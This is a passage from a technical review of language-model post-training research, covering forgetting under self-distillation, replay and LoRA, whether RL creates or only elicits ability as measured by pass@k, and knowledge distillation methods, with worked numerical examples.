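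SDPO learned mathematics faster, and after one task the averages were almost equal. SDPO then lost most of what it had gained. The frozen-teacher model's tool-use score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 during the tool-use stage, so forgetting wasn't the only problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model on tool use alone, the same method raised the score to 55.5.

The model with a moving teacher collapsed during the third stage and endlessly repeated the command that marks a final answer in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student overuses a frequent token, the teacher acquires the same bias from the student, and the teacher's corrections then make the token even more likely.

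They also prove that on-policy text doesn't by itself lead to the closest solution. In the earlier example, with two correct answers at probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the closest distribution that is always right was 0.69 nats from the original model. A teacher that has seen a demonstration of the rarer answer might give the two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. That distribution is also always right, but it is 1.28 nats away. The student moves towards it even though the student writes all the training text.

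*CRISP* (2026), which uses self-distillation to make models reason more briefly, gives an upper bound on this movement. Its measure is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two models can assign to any set of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{new},\text{old})\big]\le\sqrt{\epsilon/2}+\mathbb{E}_x[\gamma(x)]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the KL divergence that remains between student and teacher after training, and $\gamma(x)$ is how far the extra context shifts the original model's answers. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the average shift is 0.1, the student can differ from the original model by at most 0.2 on average. A full solution can therefore allow much more drift than a hint that barely changes the answers. The bound covers only prompts like those in training and assumes that the teacher keeps its original weights.

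The SDFT and SDPO results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different baselines. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly compared it with RL. When Wang and colleagues also tested SFT, on a second Qwen3 model, the average fell from 51.6 to zero after three tasks. With SDPO it fell to 11.6, and with GRPO it rose to 71.8. SFT did worse than self-distillation, as Shenfeld and colleagues also found, but its fall to zero suggests that this set-up was unusually harsh.

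The two studies disagree about whether a self-distilled model can accumulate skills, and their experiments differ in too many ways to show why. For the first Qwen3 model, Wang and colleagues followed the original SDPO work in using a learning rate ten times higher for SDPO than for GRPO, which could account for some of the extra drift. The original work found slightly less forgetting under SDPO. After training on code, the average of four other scores fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. But this was after a single task, when Wang and colleagues also found little difference in the averages.

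Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, varied the design choices in 1,200 runs on two models and five tasks. Two of the tasks contradicted the models' habits. In one of these, the arithmetic was in base nine, but the model wasn't told. How quickly the teacher followed the student mattered most. Accuracy on the new task rose with this speed up to a point that depended on the task and the model, then fell. When the teacher moved a quarter of the way towards the student at every step, the Qwen model ended at or below its starting accuracy on all five tasks. This helps explain why some researchers favour a moving teacher and others a frozen one.

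Their results also complicate the case for on-policy text. On the contradictory tasks, training on the teacher's answers raised new-task accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's, and old scores differed by less than a point. This is possibly because a teacher made from the same model writes text fairly close to the student's own. The direction of the KL had no consistent effect on forgetting. Forward KL lowered the Qwen model's scores on old benchmarks by about half a point but did not lower those of the other model, Ministral.

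SFT reached the highest new-task accuracy in most cases, but it lowered scores on old benchmarks by 3 to 21 points. For the same gain on the new task, self-distillation usually preserved more of the old abilities. Zuin and colleagues conclude that SDFT consistently outperforms SFT, as claimed, in the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, but not in new-task accuracy alone. Each of their runs trained the original model on one task, so they didn't test the long sequences of tasks in which SDPO failed.

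### Smaller updates and old data

LoRA limits an update by restricting its rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on code and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less, especially from continued pre-training on billions of tokens, but it preserved scores on unrelated tests better. LoRA does not always learn less, since high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in the later Thinking Machines experiments.

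Those later experiments focused on learning, so they don't establish that LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning once it has learned as much. The theory doesn't guarantee this either, since even a rank-1 change can move the weights in a direction that matters to an old task.

Replay, or mixing old data into the new, addresses the cause of forgetting more directly because it makes the old abilities part of the training objective again. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training language models on new corpora while replaying some of the old corpus and readjusting the learning rate. The resulting models, with up to 10 billion weights, matched models trained from scratch on all the data. The researchers used 5% old data when both corpora were English and 25% when the new one was German, so the right share depends on how much the data change.

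A developer who adapts someone else's model often lacks its original training data, but can have the model generate a substitute. For *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 on a company's internal documents. Training on documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the mix was replay data (chat prompts with Qwen's own answers), instruction-following fell only to 79%, but the model learned less from the documents, scoring 36%. The model also learned less with LoRA in this experiment, and LoRA didn't prevent the loss of instruction-following either.

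### Facts the model has never seen

A skill often builds on something the model can already partly do, but a new fact may be entirely absent from the model. Researchers can write individual facts into chosen weights, but most developers add them by further training. To test further training, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

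| Method | Every detail correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Training the model to predict the articles' text was the least effective method, perhaps because it gives little practice in answering questions about them. The comparison between SFT and SDFT is uneven because the SDFT teacher was given both the article and the answer, whereas SFT used only questions and answers. When the teacher had only the article, SDFT got every detail right on 75% of questions, and when it had only the answer, SDFT did worse still. Both results are below SFT's 80%, so SDFT's lead in the table depended on giving the teacher both.

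These scores cover only the disasters, so they don't show whether learning new facts makes a model less reliable about old ones. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by how reliably a model already answered them, then fine-tuned copies on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The models learned unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they gave more wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly, roughly in proportion to the number learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this harm but left most of the new facts unlearned.

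In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), Chen Sun and colleagues trained models on texts with surprising keywords and found that the models began to use those keywords in unrelated contexts. The less likely a keyword was before training, the stronger this effect. They reduced it by at least half, either by adding text that made the keyword less surprising or by discarding the largest weight updates. A developer can therefore identify risky texts before training by checking the probability the model assigns to their keywords.

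### Restoring what training removed

A developer who keeps the earlier checkpoint can also try to repair damage afterwards. In the company-documents experiment, Thinking Machines took the model trained on documents and chat data, had it answer general chat prompts, and used the original Qwen3 as a teacher to grade every token. Instruction-following rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. The score on the company's documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. Although the teacher had never seen the documents, it had little occasion to correct what the student had learned from them, because the prompts were general chat.

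Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same repair after SFT on their skill tasks, and it restored only part of what the model had lost across their six benchmarks. The results may differ because of which abilities the prompts exercise. The teacher can correct the student only on the answers the student writes. Almost any chat prompt requires following instructions, but far fewer require the factual knowledge or code that the benchmarks also test.

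Lost skills can also be partly recovered without further training. Wang and colleagues took the model that SDPO had trained on mathematics and moved all its weights halfway back to their earlier values. Its score on logic puzzles, which had fallen from 81.6 to 74.5, recovered to 76.4, while its competition mathematics score dropped from 56.4 to 51.7. In another version, they kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and halved those. The logic score recovered to 79.4, and the mathematics score was 50.2, still well above its original 32.7.

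## Experiments on whether training adds ability or brings out what was there

Training can raise a test score by giving a model a new ability or by making it more consistent at something it already managed now and then. More consistency won't help a developer whose model never solves a certain kind of problem. The difference also matters when judging a model before release. If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, the model could already do more than its score before training indicated, and a user who makes many attempts may get at those abilities without any training.

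### Counting many attempts

To tell the two apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 5% of single tries has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, of solving it at least once in 64 tries (pass@64). If RL raises the single-try rate tenfold, to 50%, pass@64 rises only from 96% to almost 100%, so RL may have added no new ability.

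Since nobody knows $p$, researchers generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute the chance that a random draw of $k$ answers includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They then average pass@k over all problems in the test. This average can fall while the single-try average rises. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 5% of tries. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, the single-try average rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 96% to 53%.

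A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

### Evidence that RL only makes success more frequent

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning (RL) in which a program checked the answers. For mathematics, they tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (7B, 14B and 32B) and an 8B Llama 3.1 on six benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 tries per problem. The RL models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9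 points at 128 tries. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals.

| Steps of RL | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Unseen problems, 1 try | Unseen problems, 256 tries |
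|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-try score on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solved at least once fell throughout. But base models did not always score higher when given many tries. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested scored slightly above the base model at 256 tries (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). One of the six, GRPO, fell below the base model only after longer training. These gaps amount to a handful of problems, so they are better evidence that RL added little ability than that it always removes some.

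Other researchers found similar results. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared which questions had at least one verified solution before and after RL. More questions went from having a solution to having none than the reverse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 tries and an RL version that solved 19. The RL version solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed, and the team cancelled a longer run.

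Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed the easiest problems to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So the base model can solve hard problems with valid reasoning, but a lead of one problem doesn't show that it can do so more often than the RL model.

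Reading solutions by hand can also miss errors. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two errors that cancel. It gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gives a later sum as 805 instead of 905. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues on this basis that RL does promote correct reasoning.

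Code has to pass a set of tests, so guessing can't explain the results on programming problems. On part of one programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Contamination is harder to dismiss. If a model's pre-training data included the benchmark problems or close relatives of them, the base model would already be near its limit, and RL could add little. This is a particular concern for Qwen because its pre-training was heavy in mathematics, but Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, so contamination in Qwen can't be the whole explanation.

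### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues may also have stopped training too early. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a recipe for RL with many more steps and a broad mix of tasks. A penalty in RL keeps the trained model close to a frozen copy called the reference model. ProRL periodically resets this copy, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, ProRL kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike its training data, but levelled off on others. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because coverage shrank with every extra step in the table above. ProRL changed several things at once, so its results don't show which change matters. *What Broke & Why* did not test this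 recipe and left open whether it would have worked in that project.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that a model could not have learned in pre-training. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing vowels or rotating the letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights first learned each function by fine-tuning on correct worked answers. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained some copies of the model on single functions and others on pairs applied one after the other. They held back some functions from this second stage for testing.

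| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs also helped with longer chains. On chains of five functions, the trained model led the starting model by 4 points with a single try and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand tries. One would expect the gap to widen like this if RL had enabled the model to solve new problems. With one or two functions, the gap shrank as the number of tries grew, as Yue and colleagues had found.

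This result fits the earlier theory that RL filters a model's own answers. Filtering the answers to one prompt can't produce a solution the model would never write, but all prompts share the same weights. A procedure that RL reinforces on pairs can therefore also work on chains of five, which the model almost never solved before.

The starting model is a weakness of the experiment because it had just been trained on single functions. When given three functions, it ignored the composition in more than half of its answers. The first stage of training may have caused this, in which case RL partly restored an ability that the original Llama had. Yuan and colleagues also note that their functions may not capture the complexity of real-world reasoning.

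Models seem to need practice in combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills did well on each but mostly failed on problems that needed two together, much like the model above that practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that skills learned through RL on an arithmetic puzzle carried over to larger puzzles and to new ways of nesting the operations, though some shapes of expression stayed difficult.

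Studies conflict on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it has no prior training in combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models knew every component skill, but RL on chains of three to five sub-problems achieved nothing unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. GRPO and similar methods compare the answers in a group, so if every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has at least one success in 56% of groups, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has one in only 1.6%. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already solve sometimes, whereas the chains of three to five may have been too hard to yield any reward.

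The same approach raises scores on ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model solved 40% of chains of three problems after normal RL and 69% after RL on chains of two. Both figures are averages over single tries, so they don't distinguish solving new chains from solving the same chains more often.

### What pre-training and mid-training have to supply

People outside the lab that built a model usually don't know what data it was trained on before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic stories they had generated themselves, which needed 2 to 10 operations to solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

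On new stories of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the single-try score but never raised pass@128. When RL used stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, both on these stories and on stories of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost zero. RL on stories that were too easy or too hard helped less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute had tested different levels of difficulty, and that the pessimists had used standard benchmarks that pre-training already covers well.

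A rise in pass@128 doesn't prove that an ability is new. If training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 2%, pass@128 goes from 12% to 92%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. A developer may not care about the distinction, since a solution that turns up once in a thousand tries is of little use.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pre-training data came from a second story setting, which had the same arithmetic but different people and objects. This setting appeared only in stories of two operations. When these stories made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve stories of up to 20 operations there. RL could combine elementary steps only if the model had already seen them in pre-training.

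Mid-training uses next-token training, so a model learns from every token of a correct solution, even one it would never have written, while RL can reinforce only what the model already produces. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL, using stories of 11 to 14 operations for both. On stories of that length, mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best single-try score. On longer stories, a smaller share of mid-training followed by heavy RL worked best, and combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

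Some evidence from larger models supports this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning responded to RL about as well as Qwen models. OLMo 2's gain on how-to instructions during mid-training is also consistent with this. Distillation is another way to get past a base model's limit, since the student learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote.

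### Tests on agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might do more for agents, which act over several turns and can learn from what happens. The 2026 tests of this idea are less conclusive than they appear. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 within 64 tries and the RL model solved 81. The RL model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved.

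Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of ability, but it could easily be noise. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems not used in training, each of the same two models solved three questions that the other missed. A base model that solves a question in 1% of tries also has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The comparison with SFT on the same training problems gives firmer evidence, since the RL model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, while the SFT model solved only one that the RL model missed.

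*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for information. After three rounds of RL, the model's best score in two tries exceeded the base model's best in 16. Greater consistency alone could produce this. A base model that succeeds in 5% of tries has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and raising the rate to 40% would give it a 64% chance in two. The paper also reports solutions to prompts that the model had never solved before. This is better evidence of added ability, but it has the same problem as the question counts above if the base model had only a few tries.

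### What would settle the dispute

Most of these results can be true together. RL adds little at large $k$ where the base model already solves most problems, and it can't start where the model never succeeds. In between, RL can turn rare successes into a procedure that also works on harder problems. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the label "RL" matters less than whether training changes which solutions the model can reach. Researchers still dispute how often RL does this on natural tasks, and whether it can teach a model to combine skills if the model has never seen them combined.

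A decisive experiment would need a model with a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3, so that researchers could measure how much of a task the model had already seen. They would train three branches from one checkpoint, one with RL on combined problems, one with RL on the component skills, and one with mid-training, using the same amount of compute for each. They would also have to try much harder to get the ability out of the base model, with thousands of attempts, checks on every step, and worked examples in the prompt. Yue and colleagues deliberately left such examples out, so their base models may have been capable of even more than they measured. Yuan and colleagues also gave none, and a few examples of nested functions might have been enough to bring the skill out. If the base model still failed and the RL branch succeeded within a few tries, it would be hard to argue that RL had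 only made an existing ability more reliable.

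## Experiments on distilling one model into another

Unlike RL, distillation can train a model on solutions it would never write itself, if a stronger teacher supplies them. Developers use distillation routinely. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models.

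### Soft targets

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers reveal how it generalises. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The label on a training image gives only the right answer, so they trained the student model on the teacher's whole probability distribution, which they called soft targets.

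A confident teacher gives its wrong answers probabilities too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by dividing the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the teacher's scores for an image of a 2 are 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and the student learns little beyond "this is a 2". At $T = 5$ they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, so the student can also learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

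With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, the loss is

$$L = w\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big) + (1-w)\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

The superscripts give the temperature. The constant $w$ sets the balance between teacher and label, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results with a low weight on the label. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft targets by a factor of about $T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ in the loss compensates for this. Since the teacher stays fixed, minimising the first term is the same as minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student.

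On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When trained on the large network's output probabilities, known as soft targets, the smaller network made 74. In another run, the researchers left every 3 out of the smaller network's training data. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they increased its bias toward answering "3". It had learned most of what it needed to recognize a 3 from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. However, the researchers used the test set to choose the size of the correction, so a developer without any threes could not have set it as accurately.

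### Whose text the student trains on

A language model chooses a token at every position, so the developer has to decide which text the two models should be compared on. In the simplest method, the teacher writes answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and the student learns to reproduce them:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is SFT on text generated by the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even if a developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service.

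A developer who does have the probabilities can use soft targets at every position. For a text $y$, the average divergence is

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

Ordinary soft-target distillation minimises $D(y)$ over a fixed set of texts. The student then never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the texts and the teacher supply probabilities at every position:

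$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[D(y)\big]$$

In on-policy distillation, the update treats the student's text as fixed and changes only the student's predictions at each point in it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, the gain over the starting student was 2.1 times as large as with older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. All the students had already gone through SFT, because a teacher's feedback on incoherent text is of little use.

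### Forward and reverse KL

The formula for $D(y)$ uses forward KL (teacher first), while many on-policy methods use reverse KL (student first). If the student can match the teacher exactly, both reach zero when it does. The choice matters when the student is too small or too briefly trained to match the teacher.

Suppose the teacher chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.495 (good), 0.01 (bad) and 0.495 (good), and a limited student can produce only one of two distributions.

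| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread student because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to anything the teacher often writes. That student picks the bad token a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, which nearly always writes something the teacher would write but gives one of the good answers very little probability. Agarwal and colleagues found a corresponding trade-off in summaries. Moving from forward to reverse KL reduced variety and often raised quality, and the best choice depended on the task.

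Real student models are less constrained than this one. In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), Taiqiang Wu and colleagues argued that the contrast between forward KL spreading the student's probability and reverse KL concentrating it doesn't hold for language models, because both losses lead to the same solution given enough training. They found that early in training, forward KL mainly corrects the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and reverse KL those to which it assigns low probability. Developers usually stop training well before the two converge, so the choice of loss can still affect the result.

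### What abilities pass

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT transferred its style better than its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models did little or no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. More imitation data helped little, while a larger base model helped a lot.

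Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by RL to reason at length, transferred much more. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which contained reasoning. It also ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on one of the same base models, the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
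|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test without any RL of its own. But RL had not reached its limit, since a later recipe, DAPO, brought the same base model to a score of 50 on AIME 2024 in about half the steps. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making R1, which a developer without a strong teacher would have to pay.

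Unlike the ChatGPT data, R1's text contained the working as well as the answers. But the base models had also improved between 2023 and 2025, and mathematics is easier to check and filter than open-ended conversation. The two results don't show how much each difference contributed.

On-policy distillation can further improve a student after this kind of training. The developers of Qwen3 (2025) started from an 8-billion-weight model that had learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. RL raised this score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 using 1,800. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Cui, Yan and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-weight student's score from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of AIME problems. The teacher, which scored 39.3%, was an RL-trained version of the same student, so it was the same size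 and wrote similar text.

### Whether the student can solve new problems

Learning from a teacher's text can extend what a model is able to solve. A higher score alone doesn't show this, because the student may only be succeeding more often at problems it could already solve. But Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen distilled from R1's text, and unlike their RL models, it scored higher than its base model at every number of tries.

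On-policy distillation may not enable a student to solve new problems, because the student trains on solutions it writes itself. Cui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each AIME problem before and after distillation. For each problem that only a trained student had solved, they generated another 768 answers from the original student and read the solutions. After this check, they found no problem that only a trained student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems, and the students trained by two different teachers solved 65 and 63.

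This audit favoured the original student by giving it up to four times as many tries on disputed problems. Both teachers came from the same checkpoint as the student, so they may have been able to produce few solutions that it couldn't. In the Qwen3 comparison, the score with 64 tries on AIME 2024 rose from 90.0 to 93.3 after on-policy distillation and stayed at 90.0 after RL. That difference is one problem out of 30, which is too small to settle the question.

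In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five forms of on-policy distillation on Qwen 3 and Phi-4 models, using only competition problems that the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight set-ups, even though the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when failed problems didn't dominate the training set. When the teacher comments on a failed attempt, the student apparently learns to continue that attempt more as the teacher would, which doesn't necessarily lead to a correct solution.

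The amount of teacher feedback matters little. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Bouyarmane (2026) used teacher feedback on only one or two tokens per answer, about 0.05% of the total. In most of nine teacher–student pairs, mathematics scores rose at least as much as with feedback on every token. Feedback on so few tokens can hardly teach new mathematics, so the student probably already had most of what it needed.

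A developer can combine the methods by training the student on the teacher's text before starting on-policy distillation. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* that weak students could get worse when they skipped the first step. After enough training on the teacher's text, on-policy distillation produced large gains, including in the probability of solving a problem within 32 tries. The earlier training helped even when it had hardly raised the student's accuracy.

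### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Researchers call it a capacity gap when a student learns less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple measured this for pre-training in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text. In outline,

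$$L_S = L_T + G(N_S, D_S, L_T)$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the student's size, $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on, and $G$ the part of the teacher's performance that the student fails to reach. In this formula the teacher's size and training data matter only through $L_T$.

As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls but $G$ grows. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1, and the student's loss is higher by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 respectively. The student's losses are then 2.6, 2.5 and 2.55, so the middle teacher is the best choice. Busbridge and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments and attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can fit the data, rather than to the difference in size alone.

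"Distillation Scaling Laws" also reports that distillation beats ordinary pre-training only up to a certain amount of compute or data, which grows with the student's size. If a developer needs just one student and has no teacher yet, training the student directly is the better use of compute.

The gap also appears in on-policy distillation, but it needs a different explanation there because a bigger teacher isn't always too advanced for the student. Hong and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen students with either an RL-trained teacher of the student's own size or a larger teacher from the same family. The larger teachers had higher benchmark scores, but their students barely improved, while the students of RL-trained teachers improved substantially.

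Hong and colleagues explain this by splitting the size of an update into factors. Let $u$ be the average gradient over many positions:

$$\|u\|^2 = P \times A \times C$$

$P$ measures how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, $A$ how strongly the student's weights respond to that difference, and $C$ how well the gradients from different positions agree. For example, if two positions give gradients of 1 and 0.8 for a weight, $C$ is 0.99, but if they give 1 and −0.8, $C$ is 0.01. In the second case the gradients mostly cancel, so the update is very small even though the predictions differ just as much.

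The RL-trained teachers' strongest corrections were mostly at the start of sentences and on moves that direct the reasoning, such as going back to check a step, while the larger teachers' corrections were more often on digits and mathematical facts. Learning when to check its work may be easier for a student than learning many separate facts, but the teachers also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what they corrected.

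A stronger teacher may also be unnecessary. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a company's study of its own product, reports that on financial reasoning, a model trained on its own outputs matched one taught by a stronger model.

### Learning from the exact reasoning

Commercial services often show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full text private. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports an internal study of how much this affects a student model. Every run started from the same pretrained student. Some runs used training data containing what users normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use), while others also included the teacher's exact reasoning.

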